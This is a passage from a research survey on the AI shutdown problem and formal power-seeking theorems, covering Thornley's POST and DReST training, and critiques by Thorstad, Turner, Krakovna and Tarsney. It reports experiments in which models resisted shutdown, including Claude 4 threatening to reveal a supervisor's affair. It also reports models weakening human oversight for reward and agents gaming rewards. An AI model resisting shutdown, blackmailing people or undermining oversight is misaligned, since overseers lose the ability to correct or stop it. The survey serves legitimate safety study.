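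The conditions should be simple. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares them with two more obvious targets, an agent that always does what people want and an agent with a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Both targets depend on complicated facts about people. For example, avoiding an early shutdown counts as resistance if the agent does it by manipulating its user, but not if it does it by satisfying the user. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check what it has learned. Transitivity, by contrast, can be stated in one sentence without mentioning human preferences.

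### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley applies this approach to the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Suppose it thinks people will press the button with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the pressing, and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. Let U be the future it expects if nobody presses the button and P the future it expects if somebody does, and suppose it prefers U to P.

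The proof then goes roughly as follows. Because the agent thinks one step ahead, it treats each action as a lottery over what would happen if the button were pressed and what would happen if it weren't. These futures differ slightly between actions, since in some of them the agent has tampered with the button. But the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, so it ranks these futures equally and doesn't mind swapping one for another inside a lottery. Its three actions therefore amount to a 50%, 90% or 10% chance of U. Because the agent prefers U to P, and prefers to shift probability towards what it prefers, it tries to prevent the pressing. Transitivity links these comparisons together, and menu-independence ensures that they still hold when all three actions are available. If the agent preferred P to U, it would try to cause the pressing for the same reasons.

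Thornley considers what would happen if designers trained an agent to violate each of the six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What violating it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Menu-independence | A preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on the other options | Shows some promise, but known designs have safety flaws |
| Transitivity | Ranking A at least as high as B, and B as C, means ranking A at least as high as C | May be trainable, but it is hard to see how it would help |
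| Monotonicity | The agent prefers a higher chance of what it prefers | Removes basic good sense about uncertainty |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | The agent doesn't mind moving probability between things it is indifferent between | May be trainable, but it is hard to see how it would help |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step | Leaves an agent that can't think one step ahead |
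| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Tampering doesn't matter in itself | Might help, but the aversion could be too narrow or too weak |

The best-known design that violates menu-independence comes from Stuart Armstrong, who proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley objects that such agents behave as if they were certain they would never shut down, so they have no reason to keep the button working and will make long-term investments even when they are about to shut down.

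An aversion to tampering is also hard to rely on. If developers penalise an agent in training whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, it may learn only not to block people's paths. It might still hide behaviour that people would dislike, talk them out of pressing the button, or build a decoy. An aversion strong enough to prevent tampering in training might also be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity after deployment.

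The First Theorem shows, without assuming completeness, what an agent will do if it has a preference between U and P. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and menu-independent, then whenever it lacks a preference between two lotteries, improving either one makes the agent prefer it. The agent can therefore lack a preference about when it shuts down only if it values the two futures exactly equally, which is why the fact-discovering agent described earlier lacked one in so few cases.

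Tampering with the button takes effort, but the Third Theorem shows that this won't reliably deter the agent. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that one more step without discoveries before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then it would rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than discover 50 facts and shut down. It is therefore willing to put all the effort that would have found those 50 facts into delaying its shutdown. A more patient agent would give up even more. Designers could make the agent less patient, but an agent that never gives up anything now for something better later isn't very useful.

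### Giving up completeness

The Second and Third Theorems both assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, even when either option is improved. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, if it wants paperclips, it prefers making ten to making nine when it would shut down at the same time in both cases, but it has no preference between making nine before an early shutdown and a million before a late one.

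Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition gives developers a behaviour to train. The agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan.

But an agent that chooses at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be dangerous. Thornley argues that this won't happen because a competent agent in the real world is never sure when it will shut down. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of shutting down at the first step and a 99% chance at the second, while allowing shutdown might mean the reverse. Both lotteries include the same two lengths, so POST doesn't require a random choice between them. We can expect such uncertainty because an agent that updates by conditionalization could never change its mind about a length it had given zero probability, whatever the evidence.

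Thornley then needs to assume that if an agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it won't give anything up to shift probability between them. He expects this of competent agents in general. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Three further conditions extend POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that include the same trajectory lengths. Together, these assumptions imply Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

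For example, suppose a paperclip agent can allow or resist shutdown. Resisting costs it one paperclip at the first step but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column, and allowing shutdown is better in both. In general, a neutral agent that never picks an option it likes less than another available one will not resist when resisting gives a worse result in each column. This holds even if its goals are bad, as long as it doesn't value resistance for its own sake.

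Neutrality alone doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutting down in between. The first option is better if the shutdown happens and the second is better if it doesn't. To cover such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms when it compares lotteries of any single length, and that training has fixed how utilities at different lengths compare. With transitivity and a weak version of independence, the agent then chooses the option X that has the highest value of

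Σ u_l(X_l),

where X_l is what X yields if the trajectory has length l, and u_l is the utility function for that length. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality+. The agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate.

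### When would a neutral agent still resist?

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could put toward its goals. One exception is that the paperclip agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. Having several independent ways to shut it down would make it unlikely to block them all by accident. Another is that it might build other agents that resist on its behalf. Exact copies of itself would be neutral too, though, and Thornley expects that making a non-neutral version would require a training process that people could watch for.

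The case is harder when the agent would learn something about itself by surviving. Suppose that if the paperclip agent resisted and survived, it would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. If utility is the number of paperclips, allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so a Neutrality+ agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's version of the example, this raises its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%. The reply is plausible, but it is a judgement about which cases are likely to come up and not part of the proof.

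A neutral agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only after good news. In one example, a coin toss determines whether the agent can earn an extra $3 by running for long enough. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will help it keep running if the result is favourable. More of its long trajectories will then follow a favourable toss, so their average payoff rises from $2.50 to $3.33, although no individual trajectory has improved. The agent builds the robot if doing so is free, but not if it costs $1. For similar reasons, neutral agents violate independence, which could expose them to money pumps and give them a reason to change their preferences. Thornley expects such changes and arrangements to be expensive. A neutral agent also won't spend extra to hide them, so people would probably notice in time to shut it down.

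### Training agents to be neutral

An agent that can observe everything about its situation always has a best policy that involves no randomness, so ordinary rewards won't reliably teach it to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this purpose called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same game many times but can't observe or remember how long its earlier runs lasted. In run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

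λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, which usually offer more coins. With λ = 0.8 and two lengths, choosing the same length in the second run as in the first multiplies the reward by about 0.89, and switching multiplies it by about 1.12. An agent with a memory would alternate, but an agent without one can't, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time. If it chose the same length 32 times in a row, its reward in the last run would be about 3% of normal.

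The first experiment covered only very simple agents, which learned without neural networks. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks in gridworlds. These are small mazes in which an agent moves one square at a time to collect coins. The agent shuts down after a set number of steps, but it can delay shutdown by moving onto a button. In one gridworld, the agent has two steps by default and can collect a coin worth 2. Pressing the button gives it a third step, which lets it collect a coin worth 4 instead.

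Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average fraction of the coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collects. In the example, an agent that always takes the coin worth 4 scores 0 for neutrality and 1 for usefulness. An agent that picks a length at random and then takes the better coin scores 1 on both, although it collects 3 on average instead of 4.

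Cullen and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The baseline agents earned a conventional reward for each coin. On gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training, the average scores were:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, conventional reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
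| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

DReST was meant to make the agents neutral, but it unexpectedly made them more useful too. The baseline agents did better on the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to them.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. On 1,000 test prompts, the baseline model chose the best long option every time. The DReST model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option the other 564 times. In a separate test, the models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that weakened oversight. The baseline model did this on 91% of prompts and the DReST model on 47%.

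A model that had only learned to answer at random would also score close to 50%. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up of the project, describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. DReST training used 2,048 prompts in which each option had a definite length, but the test prompts offered a chance to make a longer run more likely. As in the paperclip example, accepting raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. Training reduced the average probability of accepting from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Random answering can't explain these drops, since Qwen moved past 50% and Llama moved further away from it. The share of prompts on which accepting was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

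This is evidence that training on POST can produce something like Neutrality in a new kind of choice. But Neutrality requires the agent never to give something up to influence its shutdown, and these models would still do so about a quarter of the time if developers sampled their answers. Training brought them closer to the theorem's agent class but not into it. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so required no sacrifice, or even gave a better outcome at every length. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone, which would be safe in these tests but isn't the theorem's condition. All of these models answered single multiple-choice questions, so the results are only weak evidence about an agent that works on a task for days.

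### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad thinks that POST imposes a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. A neutral agent does its best for each possible trajectory length but ignores its power to change the length. This is like refusing to pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you kept your money. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely.

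The measure of usefulness does not reflect this loss. If the distant coin in the example gridworld were worth 400 instead of 4, an agent that picked each length half the time would collect 201 on average, rather than 400, but still score perfectly on usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They avoid scoring agents on total coins because a high score would require an agent to prefer the longer run, which POST forbids.

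The loss can be much larger when the agent's choice affects its chance of shutting down. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more if the agent shuts down before the next step and a dollar more if it doesn't.

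Thornley had already compared neutral agents with a driver who makes the tax-dodger's mistake by refusing to pay a shady character $10 to protect a car. The driver would rather lose $10 than the windshield, so refusing is a mistake. A neutral agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality but not Thorstad's complaint, since the user would still rather have $100 than $3.

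Thornley has a better reply for the user. A neutral agent that makes a reckless choice will let people shut it down and retrain it. If they train it to care about the law, so that the $2 theft has a utility of 0, working becomes better at both lengths. Developers could fix many bad choices this way, if the first theft isn't disastrous. But they can't train the agent to value a longer run as such without giving up POST. Neutral agents can still try to avoid damage. If shutdown means receiving a particular signal, a robot hit by a car hasn't shut down, so a neutral robot can still prefer to wait for a gap in the traffic.

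### Would agents resist without this training?

Whether the tax is worth accepting depends partly on how many agents would otherwise resist shutdown. In the cases that interest Thorstad, an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and someone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out this request, which is important because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10, shutting down at 0 and causing a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If the request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, and the agent would rather shut down.

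Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies to this agent. The agent now prefers the button pressed, so the theorem implies that it will try to cause the pressing. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem forbids this, but Thorstad's allows it, because it would be good for an agent on course for a catastrophe to cause its own shutdown. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares about obeying requests, since that agent minds tampering after a request.

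Both routes assume that the agent cares to some extent about what people want. An agent that wants only paperclips could learn that people fear a catastrophe and carry on. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want differs greatly from one that ignores an urgent warning about a catastrophe, and that Thornley hasn't shown that agents will be like the second. Thorstad is right, but Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed to give the agent either the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting. To justify that defence, Thornley needs to show only that such failures are a serious possibility.

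Experiments on current models provide some evidence. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The most comprehensive study, according to Thorstad, is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When a prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if that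 interfered with the task, and fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The experimenters had asked the models to finish a task and initially gave them no reason to prioritize the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether unclear instructions caused the resistance. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request the next problem. They also stopped when the instructions gave the reason for the shutdown, even though it was that a more capable system would replace the model.

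This suggests that the models were mostly trying to follow conflicting instructions rather than survive. It also fits Thorstad's view that agents can treat a clear request as a reason to stop. But shutting down would mainly have kept the models from finishing some maths problems. The experiments therefore can't show what an agent with a long-term goal of its own would do if shutdown would frustrate that goal. Thornley's theorems are about agents of this kind.

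### Putting obedience before everything else

Benavoli and colleagues also note that in Schlatter's experiment, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence. They argue that a safe agent needs to handle both incomplete preferences and preferences that rank some things above any amount of others. They want an AI system to recognise when people's preferences are incomplete, whereas Thornley wants to make the agent's own preferences incomplete.

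Their solution to the shutdown problem depends on the second kind of preference. People want the agent to shut down when they tell it to and to stay on when they don't, so the value of shutting down must depend on the instruction. This rules out a utility that adds one number for the task to another for shutting down or staying on, which is the form utility takes if preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task don't depend on each other. Even when the value of shutting down depends on the instruction, a finite penalty for evading shutdown isn't enough, because an agent facing a penalty of 1,000 will still evade shutdown for a task worth 1,001.

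Benavoli and colleagues drop the Archimedean property, under which enough of a smaller quantity always exceeds a larger one. Their agent first compares options by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This lexicographic ordering could also rank a developer's instructions above a user's. They acknowledge that an agent would find such priorities hard to learn from data about people's preferences. A finite set of choices also can't distinguish an absolute priority from one with a very large but finite weight.

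An absolute priority would deal with Thornley's worry that a trained aversion to tampering may be too weak, but not with the worry that it may be too narrow, because the agent must still recognise that building a decoy button is a way of evading shutdown. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent will also reject a plan that has even a one-in-a-billion greater chance of ending in evasion than another, however badly the other plan does the task. Almost any two plans will differ slightly in this way, so the agent may hardly ever consider the task. A designer could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but then its preferences would violate transitivity, and a series of steps that were each too small to count could add up to a serious risk.

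## What can be proved about agents whose goals are unknown?

Designers who follow Thornley's approach try to choose what their agent will care about, but a forecaster may not know what other people's agents will want. Several researchers have therefore looked for theorems that don't assume any particular goal.

The theorems start from instrumental convergence, an idea from Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring money, because these are useful for many final goals. For example, a robot that has been switched off can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips. But the pattern can't hold for every goal, because an agent might want nothing except to shut down. The theorems are therefore about what most goals favour, and their value depends on what "most"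 means.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. They assume that the agent acts in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy for some reward function, but they don't assume which one.

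Their main example is the small world described earlier, in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down. Each room has two states. The agent can stay in either state of the right room, but in only one state of the left room. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by

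POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount rate, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is an average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total to reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The room on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With γ at 0.9, the room on the left has a power of about 0.59.

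These numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. If we knew that the agent's only reward was for being shut down, shutdown would have the most power. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes going right better. Every permutation that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many permutations favour right as favour left. The argument works because the room on the right contains a copy of the room on the left, plus additional options.

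The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. In the example, shutting down is best only if its reward is at least as high as the rewards of the three other states where the agent could stay for ever. If all the rewards are different, shutting down is best in at most a quarter of the permutations. In the real game of Pac-Man, a move towards a ghost ends the game, while any other move leaves thousands of possible endings. By the same reasoning, staying alive is best under most reward functions. Most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

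Even within this setting, most reward functions can favour an action that doesn't seek power, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few with large gains can raise it even when most favour another action.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real agents make mistakes, so an optimal policy is a lot to assume. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't need it. In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible utility functions:

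| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Each of the two utility functions that favour death has two variants that favour survival. We get one by swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, and the other by swapping those of death and the apple. The four variants are all different, so four utility functions favour survival and two favour death.

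The player doesn't have to choose the best outcome for this to work. It is enough that swapping utilities can redirect its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let θ be whatever setting directs a decision rule, such as a utility function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that turn every setting favouring A into a permitted setting favouring B, and the settings they produce are all different. It follows that, among the permutations of any θ,

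number of settings favouring B ≥ n × number of settings favouring A.

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. If surviving led to 500 times as many possible endings as dying did, n would be 500.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that many decision rules satisfy this inequality when B contains n copies of A. These include maximising expected utility, minimising it, choosing at random with better options more likely, and taking the best of a few randomly drawn options. They also include satisficing (accepting anything above a threshold) and quantilizing (choosing at random from some top fraction of the options). The squaring agent also satisfies the inequality in the Pac-Man example, since it behaves like any other maximiser when outcomes are certain. An agent that picks death whatever its setting is not retargetable.

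This class of agents is much wider than the class of optimal ones, and some of its members show that the conclusion now implies little. A rule that treats the outcomes alike apart from their utilities must choose each one a third of the time on average over the six settings. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so the average chance of survival is two-thirds, the same as for an agent that picks an outcome at random. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives in the two settings where death has a utility of 0, and has an even chance of choosing death in the other four. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two settings and never less likely, which is enough to satisfy the theorem.

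The agent still needs some competence, because it has to be able to bring about the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could make it leave. A better algorithm might stay there to collect a key if the key is worth more than a sword a few rooms away. Swapping the two rewards would then make it go to the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, since people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks.

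The count also depends on what the settings apply to. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it moves down. If θ assigns a reward to each first move, every setting that favours moving down has four variants that favour another move, so the player dies under most settings. If θ assigns rewards to what happens later, most settings favour moving down, because survival makes many more endings possible. Both counts are correct, so a forecaster has to know whether the agent cares about its moves or their results to tell which count is relevant.

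Most importantly, the inequality counts settings but doesn't show which one the agent will have. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings favour survival, but if the designer always sets the number to 1, the agent always dies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the earlier paper, noting that some permutations may be much more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

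### Reward and learned goals

A reward function is also not the same thing as an agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, rewards determine how training changes a neural network, making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The trained network may pursue something other than reward, or nothing we would call a goal. Turner made this argument in a 2022 essay, and Turner and Tadepalli warn that they are speaking loosely when they treat a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants.

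Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. First, the developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded according to how few dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the agent may learn the wrong goal even when the developers reward the right thing, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When it later had plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

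The first power-seeking theorems assume that an agent's policy is optimal for its reward function, so they don't apply to an agent merely because it was trained on one. Retargetability is less demanding, because θ can be the reward function used in training and the decision rule can be the whole training process. The theorem then requires only that changing the rewards would change what the trained agent does. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities without making reward itself the goal. In principle, someone could test this version of the assumption by permuting the rewards, retraining and observing what the new agent does.

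Turner has since become more critical of the first paper, saying that it wrongly treats reward as what the agent pursues and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about aligning AI. Turner still considers the second paper informative about agents that choose according to results they care about, such as how many diamonds they end up with. But in a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner criticises some prominent counting arguments about deceptive AI, in which people infer that something is likely from the number of ways it could happen. Anyone using the power-seeking theorems to make a prediction about real agents has to add a similar inference.

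### Goals that fit the training data

To predict what a trained agent will do, we need some link between training and the goals it produces. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that everything it did in training was optimal for that goal. They call the set of all such reward functions the training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

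Training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, as it does in CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit the data. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else, and from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training. It can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutting down is worth 10, the agent could instead stay for ever in a state worth 4 per step, and γ is 0.5. Staying is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 4 and staying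 is worth 20, so the agent stays. The swap doesn't change the reward for any state the agent visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is also in the set. If there are n such states, each reward function that favours shutdown can be swapped into n others that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in the set therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is 9.

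Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask others to relax them. One of these, that no reward is negative, matters a great deal. Suppose every reward is between −10 and −1, γ is 0.99, and the agent will run forever unless it shuts down. Running forever then gives a total discounted reward of at most −100, while shutting down gives at least −10, so all these reward functions favour shutdown. The result therefore depends on whether the rewards for staying on are positive or negative overall, which is part of the goal we assumed was unknown.

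The swap also has to leave the agent's behaviour in training optimal. This is easy to guarantee if the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training, as when the coin is in a different place. But if the agent could have reached them, its choices in training can rule out some rewards for those states. Suppose the agent often walked past a door in training and never opened it. Then a reward function that puts something very valuable behind the door doesn't fit its behaviour.

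### What follows from expected utility alone

Tarsney models an agent without making assumptions about rewards or training. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and it maximises the expected value of some utility function over those outcomes. Because the agent's goals are unknown, Tarsney supposes that the utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment of utilities is, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The results have to hold for every such distribution.

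An agent has more power, in this framework, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney compares four ways of making this precise:

| How the larger range compares with the smaller | Which option an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| It contains the smaller range and more | The larger, more often than the smaller |
| It extends beyond the smaller range in every direction | The larger, almost certainly |
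| It contains a relabelled copy of the smaller range and more | The larger, at least as often as the smaller |
| It extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | The larger, more often than the smaller |

Money might make an agent more powerful in the second sense, if it raises the agent's chance of success whatever its goal is. In that case the agent will accept some risk, or give something up, to get it. Surviving gives an agent more power than dying, in at least the first sense, if by doing nothing it could bring about whatever would have followed its death. Learning something without giving anything up also gives it more power in at least the first sense, a result closely related to Good's theorem.

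These results depend on expected utility maximisation. For example, when the squaring agent refuses free information, it chooses a smaller range of lotteries over a larger one.

In the third row, having more options doesn't always attract more agents. Suppose that going up gives an agent outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the up lottery into the first down lottery, so going down offers a copy of the up lottery and one more option. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so agents are as likely to go up as down.

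Many pairs of options can't be ranked by any of these measures, and Tarsney proves that no measure could rank them all and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, has an expected utility of 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option attracts more agents depends on how many are of each kind, and we can't infer that from not knowing their goals.

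The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better than to have it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them hold one another in check and seeking power is risky.

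### Is a symmetric distribution a fair description of ignorance?

All these approaches treat different assignments of the same utilities or rewards alike. Turner and colleagues count each permutation equally, Krakovna and Kramar give each goal that fits the training data the same probability, and Tarsney's distributions don't favour any outcome over another. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* began a series of criticisms of the theorems, the most important of which concerns this assumption.

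In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that current systems don't fit Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, because they learn general features such as theft and respond to them in new cases. In Thorstad's example, you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never been in this situation, but you learned from other situations that stealing is wrong, and adding more bad options would hardly change the chance that you walk away. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal the albino snake as to leave it alone, and each further bad option would make it less likely to leave the snake alone.

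CoinRun provides evidence for both sides. It shows that an agent can do well in training and still learn a goal its developers didn't intend. But once the coin had moved, the agent ran to the end of the level, as it had in training, rather than picking a destination at random. The training-compatible set, as formally defined, also includes reward functions that favour running back to the start, so training didn't make every goal compatible with it equally likely.

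A natural reply is that the symmetry assumption expresses our ignorance of an agent's goals and isn't meant to describe training. Tarsney uses it this way, and explicitly offers no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, it would be arbitrary to think one outcome more likely than another to be its favourite.

One difficulty with this reply is that its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count dying to each of four ghosts as a different outcome, Pac-Man has four ways to die and two ways to survive, and most permutations favour death. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar point by imagining that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies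 that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states isn't a good way to predict what such an agent will do.

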